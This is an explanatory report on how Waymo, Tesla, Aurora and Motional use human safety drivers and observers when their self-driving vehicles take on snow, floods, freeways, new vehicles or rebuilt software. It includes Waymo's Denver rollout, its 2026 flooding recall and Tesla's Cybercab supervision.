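The October 2025 post listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions Waymo's cars already drove in successfully, but described the company as working to improve their ability to drive in snow. Readers could easily have taken that month's announcement about preparing for winter to mean that the cars were already ready for snow.

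The following winter was Waymo's broadest test. Waymo (2025) said it looked forward to the sixth-generation Driver navigating Detroit's streets that season and announced the start of driving in Minneapolis, with a mixed fleet of Jaguars and Zeekr vans. In March 2026 it released footage of its cars on snowy or slushy streets in six cities, including Philadelphia, where they had a driver at the wheel, according to PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026). The footage shows that the system could drive in those scenes, but Waymo chose which clips to release, so the footage doesn't show how often conditions were too difficult for it.

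### Denver's missing winter

Denver was meant to supply some of the evidence on driving in snow. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* reports that the city averages about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, the coldest city Waymo had served before Denver. When Waymo arrived in September 2025, it planned to open to the public early in 2026. It was modest about snow from the start, and the Denver Gazette (2025) reported that people shouldn't expect a Waymo to take them to the ski resorts on Interstate 70 in a snowstorm anytime soon.

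Denver then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century. About a dozen Waymos drove there with specialists at the wheel, but there was very little snow. The company argued that this hardly mattered because the entire fleet benefits from each vehicle's experience, including in Minneapolis snowstorms (Fish (2026), in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*).

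Much of that argument is sound, because snow affects lidar and ice affects braking in the same way in both cities. Knowledge of local conditions carries over less well, since cities differ in which streets they plough, where the ploughs leave snowbanks, and how soon the afternoon sun melts snow that refreezes after dark. Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp told Westword that the company was still working on pickup points around snowbanks, charging in freezing temperatures, and fitting its operations around road maintenance and closures.

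Because the winter was mild, Waymo also missed a chance to practice without a driver. Employees began taking driverless rides only in July, and by 21 August many of the cars were running empty (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*). Public rides started on 1 September (Blyn, 2026, *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver*), at first only for selected people.

The whole employee stage therefore took place in summer. Waymo could learn how its crews retrieved a stuck car from a dry street, but not how they would reach one behind a snowbank while the ploughs were out. It also could not find out whether an empty car would stop in a sensible place when snow hid the kerb. Waymo has said that its cars are designed to stop safely when conditions deteriorate, but in a snowstorm dozens of them might need a safe place to stop at about the same time.

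Opening before winter was still defensible because Waymo could run driverless cars on dry days and withdraw them on snowy ones, and most days in Denver are dry, even in January. The decision makes the city's safety depend more on how reliably Waymo stops the cars when it snows than on how well they drive in snow.

### What Colorado could demand

According to Hoodline's (2026) summary of a Denver Post report, state regulators and local leaders said in March 2026 that they would not approve full commercial service until they had seen how the cars handled ice and snow. Denver's weather provided few opportunities for such a demonstration.

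Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reported on officials' November briefing to a city council committee. A 2017 state law prevents cities from regulating automated vehicles, so Denver can't issue a permit for them or require Waymo to share data. Waymo's permit comes from the Colorado Public Utilities Commission, which had no application form for automated vehicles and classed them as "luxury limousines". Waymo ticked a box to certify that its technology was safe, and no public official gave an opinion on that.

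On this account, Waymo did not have to pass anyone else's winter test. The officials' statement in March seems to have been a request, or a misunderstanding of their powers. In the European Union, by contrast, regulators approve weather limits as part of a vehicle's operational design domain, TNW notes, and a vehicle that reaches the edge of that domain has to perform a manoeuvre to minimise risk.

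Police told the same committee that they had handled four crashes involving Waymos since the cars began driving in Denver. No one was injured, and Waymo was not at fault in any of them. The record is reassuring, but almost all of it comes from a mild winter, a summer and an autumn. Waymo has told the city that it will probably expand late in 2026, so it may be adding territory during its first driverless winter there.

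### The first snow of 2026–27

Alaska News reported that Waymo set out its winter plan on 5 November 2026, saying it validates its system in snowy cities "with trained human drivers behind the wheel". Waymo plans to limit or pause the service when the weather goes beyond what it has validated, and "those pauses may last for hours or even days". Spokesperson Ethan Teicher had earlier told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo would treat snow as a cautious driver would and stop if conditions were outside the scope of its technology.

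If Waymo applies the policy in Denver, a car there could therefore be driverless one day and have a specialist in the seat the next. But the company has not said how much snow its empty cars may drive in, so people can't tell from a policy of pausing beyond tested limits whether the cars would stop for an inch of slush or only for a foot of powder.

There appears to be no public account of what Waymo did when snow first reached Denver that season, or whether any of its cars carried passengers through it. *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported on 23 November that the company was still testing in snow and winter conditions despite its Denver launch. Waymo would therefore most likely pause or tightly restrict service in anything heavier than a dusting, though this is an inference from its stated policy.

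By autumn, Waymo had driven more than 300 million driverless miles, but its published safety data ran only to June and included no snow, according to Alaska News. Steven Waslander, a robotics professor at the University of Toronto, said in February that no commercial automated service was operating in winter conditions or freezing rain, but that his group's research had found many winter conditions "reasonably manageable".

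### The flooding recall

Floods have shown more clearly how Waymo responds when bad weather catches its driverless cars. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed, but kept going. Waymo reported the defect to the federal regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), saying that on faster roads its cars could slow for such water without stopping and might then lose control.

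The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The car had detected the water but made the wrong decision about what to do next, so better sensors would not have prevented this failure. Waymo gave no cause in the filing. The decision is difficult because cameras and lidar detect the surface of the water more easily than its depth, and a car that stopped for every large puddle on a 40 mph road would risk being hit from behind.

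Waymo restricted the fleet the same day, using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The restriction was only interim, and on 11 May the regulator told Waymo it would have to file an amended report describing the final remedy (NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026)).

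Neither the filing nor the letter mentions specialists. Waymo probably narrowed the domain first because a map change reached all 3,791 vehicles within hours, while a change to how the cars judge water needed development and testing. Putting a specialist in every car for two eight-hour shifts would have required about 7,600 specialists a day, most of whom would have seen only dry roads. Waymo may well have used specialists later to test new software, but it has not said so.

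Flash floods still caught several Waymos in Atlanta in May, about a month after the restriction. One needed recovery and a handful of others were "temporarily waylaid", according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. A restriction based on forecasts and maps works only if it covers the right street at the right time, and flash floods give little warning of where or when they will happen. The April restriction also targeted faster roads, so a slower street could flood without triggering it.

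Waymo then paused service in several cities that month, including Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. San Antonio waited longest for an announced return. According to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026), Waymo used the pause there for software updates and operational changes, including work on detecting floodwater, and resumed service in September. It opened the service to everyone in the city on 14 October.

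Waymo can end a weather pause when the roads dry, but its San Antonio pause continued through dry weather until the company had changed its system. That makes it more like the freeway halts, except that Waymo didn't announce a supervised stage for San Antonio.

### San Francisco in November

Flooding still caused problems after this work. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. One Waymo blocked a flooded intersection beside the Panhandle, a park in San Francisco, and another sat disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 am, after its cars had begun to obstruct streets.

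In April the car had entered water it should have avoided. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) said some of the cars there seemed "unable (or unwilling)" to go through water. Fixing the first problem may have contributed to the second. If engineers make a car more cautious about floods, it will enter fewer of them but stop in front of more, and a car stopped at a junction can hold up a fire engine. Waymo hasn't explained the November failures, so this connection is only a possibility.

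Five days later, at 4 am on Monday 23 November, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before the bad weather arrived, having discussed the forecast with the mayor's office for several days. It cited a forecast week of storms, unusually high tides and official warnings to avoid unnecessary travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Stopping in advance was the better decision because cars can't block junctions while they are in a depot.

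Waymo already knew how to shut down for a flash flood warning, because it had done so in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025 (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*). So on 18 November, either the forecast gave too little warning or the company had set its threshold for stopping too high.

Pausing service does have drawbacks that crash rates don't measure. San Francisco riders lost service during Thanksgiving week, and some presumably drove themselves through the rain instead. The drawbacks would be worse in a snowy city. A flooded street may drain in a day, but ice can stay on a shaded side street for a week, and people who rely on robotaxis to get to work can't wait for all of it to melt.

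### Where specialists fit

Specialists are therefore poorly suited to emergencies. Waymo would need to keep enough of them on call for storms that come a few times a year, and a car on ice has no more grip when a person takes over from the computer. Supervision is also least useful when the danger is too little time to stop.

Human supervision is much more useful for extending what the cars can do. An operator that always pauses its fleet for snow keeps it safe but learns almost nothing about driving in snow, so it will have to pause again next year. In November 2026, Waymo sought a longer winter and began testing the Ojai and the Hyundai IONIQ 5 in Fairbanks, Alaska. *But can it swing through a coffee hut?* (Herbert, 2026) reported that Waymo gave so little notice that residents were surprised to see the cars. A Waymo spokesman said that a specialist would be at the wheel (RedState's *Robotaxis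 in Fairbanks?*, 2026). Jackson Fox, who directs transport planning in the area, thought the tests could be safe on that condition.

Fairbanks gets about five feet of snow in an average winter, less than Buffalo, but the snow covers the ground for about half the year. Waymo planned to collect data in heavy snowfall and run closed-course tests. That should protect it from another winter like Denver's, but it won't teach the company much about Denver's traffic. Fairbanks also has less than four hours of daylight in midwinter, so the cars will get more practice in the dark than in low sun glaring off wet snow.

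Waymo could collect some of that evidence in Denver. If its 60 cars there each drove 150 miles a day with specialists aboard, they would cover 9,000 miles a day. Six snowy days would add 54,000 miles, possibly as many as Waymo had driven in snow in all the years up to October 2025. The Ojais in Denver still had steering wheels in August, so a specialist could take over. Waymo would need at least 60 specialists who could come in when the forecast changed, and riders would have no service in the meantime, just as they would during a pause.

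## Do other operators draw the line in the same places?

Like Waymo, other companies have put people back in their vehicles when changing where or how they drive. Tesla did so for freeways, and the self-driving truck company Aurora because a truck maker asked it to. These people sat in different seats and had different levels of control over the vehicle, so "safety monitor" can mean anything from a driver to a passenger with a stop button.

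### Tesla's monitor changes seats

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee supervised each car from the front passenger seat. Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear what influence these monitors had over the cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*, they kept a finger on a kill switch, so they could presumably stop the car but not easily steer it.

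On 1 September 2025, Tesla began taking riders onto highways and moved the monitor into the driver's seat. Tesla said it did this only on trips that included a highway. ArenaEV quoted the company as calling the change "a self-imposed cautious first step toward expanding to highways".

A stop button is a tolerable safeguard on a quiet street, where a stopped car is mostly a nuisance. On a highway, it leaves the car in a lane where others approach at 65 mph. A person at the steering wheel can instead keep the car moving and pull onto the shoulder.

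Several reporters suspected a legal motive. Burnett, in *Tesla moves its robotaxi monitors to the driver’s seat*, noted that the change coincided with Texas Senate Bill 2807 taking effect, and Gizmodo wrote that Tesla appeared to be yielding to regulators. But the law did not require companies to have state authorisation until 2026. A legal duty to have someone at the wheel would presumably also have covered city streets, where Tesla said the monitors stayed in the passenger seat. Tesla's own explanation fits these facts better, though the company may have had both reasons.

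Waymo's supervised freeway driving led to driverless freeway rides, but Tesla's hasn't so far. In December 2025, Kothari (2025) reported in *Tesla Is Finally Letting Robotaxis Drive Solo In Austin* that Tesla had begun tests with no monitor in the car. The following month, Tesla announced that it was running robotaxis without monitors on board. Hurd (2026) pointed out in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* that the monitors were following in separate vehicles. A monitor in a following car can't grab the wheel but can quickly reach a robotaxi that gets stuck.

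By 20 August 2026, Tesla's whole Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). But the cars no longer used highways, as Tesla had dropped freeway trips from its public service rather than keep them supervised.

That choice can make trips much longer. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) describes a robotaxi that took 70 minutes to cross north Austin, a trip that normally takes about ten minutes by highway. Riders thought the car was also avoiding level crossings, so it had to follow a railway line south until it reached a bridge. Together the two restrictions sent the car across the city, though either alone might have added a few minutes.

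### A taxi with no steering wheel

The car on that trip was a Cybercab, a two-seater that Tesla designed as a robotaxi. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the vehicles have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. This makes them awkward to supervise because a safety driver would have no fixed controls for taking over.

Tesla gets around this by putting steering wheels and test drivers in some prototypes. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, which the outlet wrote with AI and then edited, lists four crashes of these supervised cars in September 2026. Three happened on highways, in Philadelphia, Austin and Tampa, and the Philadelphia car was travelling at 53 mph. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*, which draws on Electrek's account of the same federal data, also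 reports that test drivers were aboard. Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell who or what caused them.

AutoGuide says Tesla uses test drivers because it lacks driverless permits in some states. That can't explain why one was in the car that crashed in Austin, where Tesla was already carrying the public in Cybercabs with no driver. A more likely reason is that the car was on a highway. If so, Tesla draws the same line as Waymo, which ran the Ojai without a driver on city streets before doing so on freeways.

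Tesla also seems to have brought a person back for the Cybercab on slower roads. *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026) reported on 1 July that the company was testing the version without a steering wheel in Austin. In August, a Cybercab with a safety monitor drove into a water-filled pothole in a car park at 5 mph. Tesla's other robotaxis in the city were apparently running without monitors by the second half of that month. One crash report can't show how many Cybercabs carried monitors, or for how long, but it is some evidence that Tesla treated the new vehicle more cautiously than the old one.

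That stage was short, whatever it involved. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs on 3 September, nine weeks after Curry's report, whereas Waymo took about six months to move the Ojai from driverless operation to general release. On the same day, NHTSA opened an audit into the technical basis for Tesla's certification that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. The audit is separate from the question of how well the car drives.

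Nobody inside a public Cybercab can drive it, but a remote operator may be able to. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that Tesla's crash statistics include collisions in which a remote operator was assisting the car or had taken control of it. Waymo's remote assistance workers only advise its driving system. A driverless Tesla may therefore be under more human control than a driverless Waymo.

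It is hard to know how much more. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* says Tesla does not disclose how often remote staff intervene or how many cars each of them covers. In August, a rider filmed a Tesla creeping back and forth in front of a row of plastic posts before driving through them, and nobody outside the company knows whether a remote operator was involved. Remote control might be an adequate substitute for a monitor in a car park, but it is a poor one at freeway speeds.

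### What Tesla's driverless miles show

Tesla reported that its robotaxis drove 3.1 million miles with no safety employee aboard between 22 January and 18 October 2026 and injured nobody. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. The injury count covers only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Even so, the difference would be too large to explain by chance if the human estimate is valid for the low-speed streets that Tesla's cars use.

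The figures provide much less evidence about new conditions. Only 113,000 of those miles were in rain. On Tesla's estimate, human drivers have one injury crash about every 340,000 miles, so they would probably have injured nobody in 113,000 miles either. A clean record in the rain rules out only injury rates above about one in 38,000 miles. The 862,000 miles at night are more useful because human drivers would be expected to have two or three injury crashes over that distance, if darkness did not change their rate.

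The total provides almost no information about freeways. UA.News reports that the highest speed before any of the 43 crashes in Tesla's robotaxi filings was 29 mph, and the median was 1 mph. A car at 65 mph has five times as much kinetic energy as one at 29 mph. Tesla leaves its supervised miles, including those in the Cybercabs with steering wheels, out of the total, so the public can't see how often its test drivers had to step in on highways.

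In December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari wrote in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it wasn't clear whether this total included supervised driving. It probably did, because the company's live count of miles without an employee aboard was about 3.6 million in late October and had been growing by roughly half a million a week.

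### The truck maker's observer

Aurora started on freeways, which Waymo and Tesla left until later. Its trucks haul freight between cities, mostly on interstates, and in spring 2025 it began running them without a driver between Dallas and Houston, by day and in good weather. It then had to validate driving at night, in rain and on longer routes.

Within about two weeks of announcing the service, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said in May 2025 that Paccar, which makes the trucks, had asked for this because the base vehicle contained some prototype parts. The road, the weather and the software had not changed. Urmson said the trucks could drive safely without the person, and that Aurora had agreed out of respect for a long-standing partner.

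An observer had already been riding in the back on some trips, and Aurora moved that person to the front. The observer was not supposed to drive, and Aurora's system remained responsible for everything, including pulling over if something went wrong.

This arrangement fits none of the usual stages. The truck isn't driverless in the ordinary sense, since someone sits behind the wheel, but it isn't quite supervised either, because that person isn't there to take over as a safety driver would. Aurora continued to call the trips driverless, which fairly describes who was driving but could mislead a motorist who saw a person in the cab and assumed they were in charge.

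The observer's value is also uncertain. If a prototype part failed, a person in the driver's seat might help, but only if they were alert and allowed to act. An observer told not to drive may hesitate, and has even less reason than a safety driver to stay attentive through hours of uneventful interstate. Aurora had a commercial interest in denying that its trucks needed the observer, and Paccar had one in avoiding blame for an accident. Neither published enough about the parts for outsiders to judge who was right.

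Aurora meanwhile added driverless night driving in the summer of 2025 and a second driverless route, from Fort Worth to El Paso, that autumn. By early 2026 it had also cleared its system for rain, fog and strong wind. Other Aurora trucks hauled freight with trained operators at the wheel, so the company could gather supervised miles on a new route without withdrawing driverless trucks from an established one.

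Night driving depends largely on how far ahead the sensors can detect objects. Aurora claims that its long-range lidar detects objects more than 450 metres (about 1,480 feet) away in the dark. A loaded truck that slows at 0.2 g needs around 700 feet to stop from 65 mph, which leaves about eight seconds to recognise an obstacle and start braking. Headlights reach only a fraction of that distance, so darkness may affect Aurora's system less than it affects a human driver. Rain probably affects the system more than darkness does, because it affects both the sensors and the brakes.

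Aurora's progress is harder to interpret because an observer still sat in the driver's seat of its Paccar trucks as it expanded to new hours and routes. Those trips did not fully test what would happen when a truck with an empty cab needed help. Aurora planned to run a later fleet of trucks from the manufacturer International without an observer, which supports its account that the observer was there because of the truck, not the road.

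### When only the software changes

A company that changes its software can lose much of its evidence even if it keeps the same car on the same streets. Motional, Hyundai's self-driving company, is the clearest example. It paused its commercial service in 2024 after one of its owners, the car-parts company Aptiv, stopped funding it. It then rebuilt its driving software around a large neural network that handles much of the work previously divided among smaller models and hand-written rules.

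Motional brought the rebuilt system back in stages. In early 2026, its employees were riding in Las Vegas with a safety operator behind the wheel. The company planned to let the public ride under the same supervision and to remove the operator by the end of the year. It opened its driverless service through Uber on 2 December.

Motional's earlier public rides also had operators, so it had not gone from driverless service back to supervision when it restarted with operators after a rebuild. It would probably have needed a supervised stage even with its old software, so the case doesn't show that the rebuild alone was the reason for the supervision.

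Engineers have good reasons to supervise a rebuilt system anyway. If they change one rule about how long a car waits at a stop sign, they can identify and test the situations where the rule applies. That may not be possible once a trained network replaces the rules. Retraining the network to merge better could also change how it passes a cyclist, and the engineers might not know which situations to recheck.

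Old recordings are still useful for testing, but the old system's safety record is weak evidence of how safe its replacement is. Motional has logged more than a million test miles, according to The Korea Times, but that total isn't broken down by old and new software. If only 300,000 of those miles came after the rebuild, having no failures over them would rule out only failure rates above one in 100,000 miles.

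Software can also change what a takeover count measures. Hurd describes a feature Tesla added that makes the car keep trying to recover from errors that would previously have made it hand control to the driver immediately. He thinks this is probably why Tesla became so much more confident. A car with nobody in the driver's seat needs that ability, but if the car makes a mistake and recovers on the third attempt, the company records no takeover. Comparing takeovers before and after such an update would therefore exaggerate how much the driving had improved.

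A complete software rebuild can invalidate at least as much evidence as a move to a new city, even if the place, vehicle and conditions stay the same. Bringing back human supervision for every update would delay useful fixes, so for small changes it makes more sense to replay old recordings and release the update to part of the fleet first. Updates that fall between the two, such as retraining one large part of the system, are harder to judge.

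### Why the practices differ

| Operator and change | Person's seat | What the person could do | Reported reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, highway trips from September 2025 | Driver's | Steer and brake | Caution about highways | Unclear, but Tesla's Austin robotaxis were avoiding highways a year later |
| Tesla, Cybercab prototypes in 2026 | Driver's | Steer and brake | No driverless permit in some states | Still in use in September 2026 |
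| Aurora, trucks with prototype parts from May 2025 | Driver's | Observe, with no driving role | Truck maker's request | No end date announced at the start |
| Motional, rebuilt software in 2026 | Driver's | Steer and brake | Planned stage before driverless service | Most of 2026 |

Tesla is probably cautious about freeways mainly because of technological limits, since Texas would let it add them without further approval. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, acknowledged on the October 2026 earnings call that the main obstacles to expansion were still technological, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). He expected them to become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027.

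In California, the law explains Tesla's use of safety drivers better than the difficulty of the streets does. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* reports that Tesla keeps a safety driver in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area because it doesn't want to give its data to the state's DMV. The company runs driverless cars in Texas and Florida, so the Bay Area drivers are not good evidence that it considers the streets there too difficult.

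Officials in Beijing have gone further and specified where the employee sits. In April 2022, they allowed Baidu's Apollo Go and another Chinese company, Pony.ai, to carry the public with nobody in the driver's seat, as long as an employee sat in the front passenger seat. In March 2023, they allowed both companies to remove that employee. The passenger seat was therefore a step towards driverless service in Beijing, whereas Tesla started with its monitor in that seat and had to move the monitor back to the driver's seat when the cars went faster. The Beijing permits covered the service as a whole, so it isn't clear from them whether the companies would have to repeat these steps for a new expressway or a new model.

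When different companies build the vehicle and the driving system, the vehicle maker can press for human supervision. Paccar could ask for an observer because Aurora depended on its trucks. Tesla builds the Cybercab, writes its software and runs the app, so there is no separate manufacturer that could make such a request. Tesla can therefore move faster, but it loses a check by people who know the vehicle well and have their own reasons to worry about it. NHTSA began its audit of the Cybercab only after the cars had started carrying passengers.

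Tesla also has strong commercial reasons to hurry. Clubic reported that its profit fell by 43% in the third quarter of 2026, and chief executive Elon Musk has told investors to expect robotaxis to become an important business in the second half of 2027. The company has begun inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Leaving out the steering wheel presumably saves money on every car, but Tesla then can't simply add a safety driver if it discovers a problem.

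Tesla will face more pressure to use freeways as its service spreads. In December, it was adding Round Rock and Cedar Park, suburbs north of Austin where trips into the city can be very slow without freeways. It had said in October that it planned to extend the service to faster roads and more kinds of weather before the end of the year.

Tesla opened Cybercab rides in Dallas in the same month that Waymo stopped its freeway rides across the country. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* contrasted the two, presenting Tesla as speeding up and Waymo as facing setbacks. But Tesla had not yet taken on the kind of driving that caused Waymo's trouble. Before it does, it could send supervised Model Ys, or the Cybercabs with steering wheels, to freeway construction zones.
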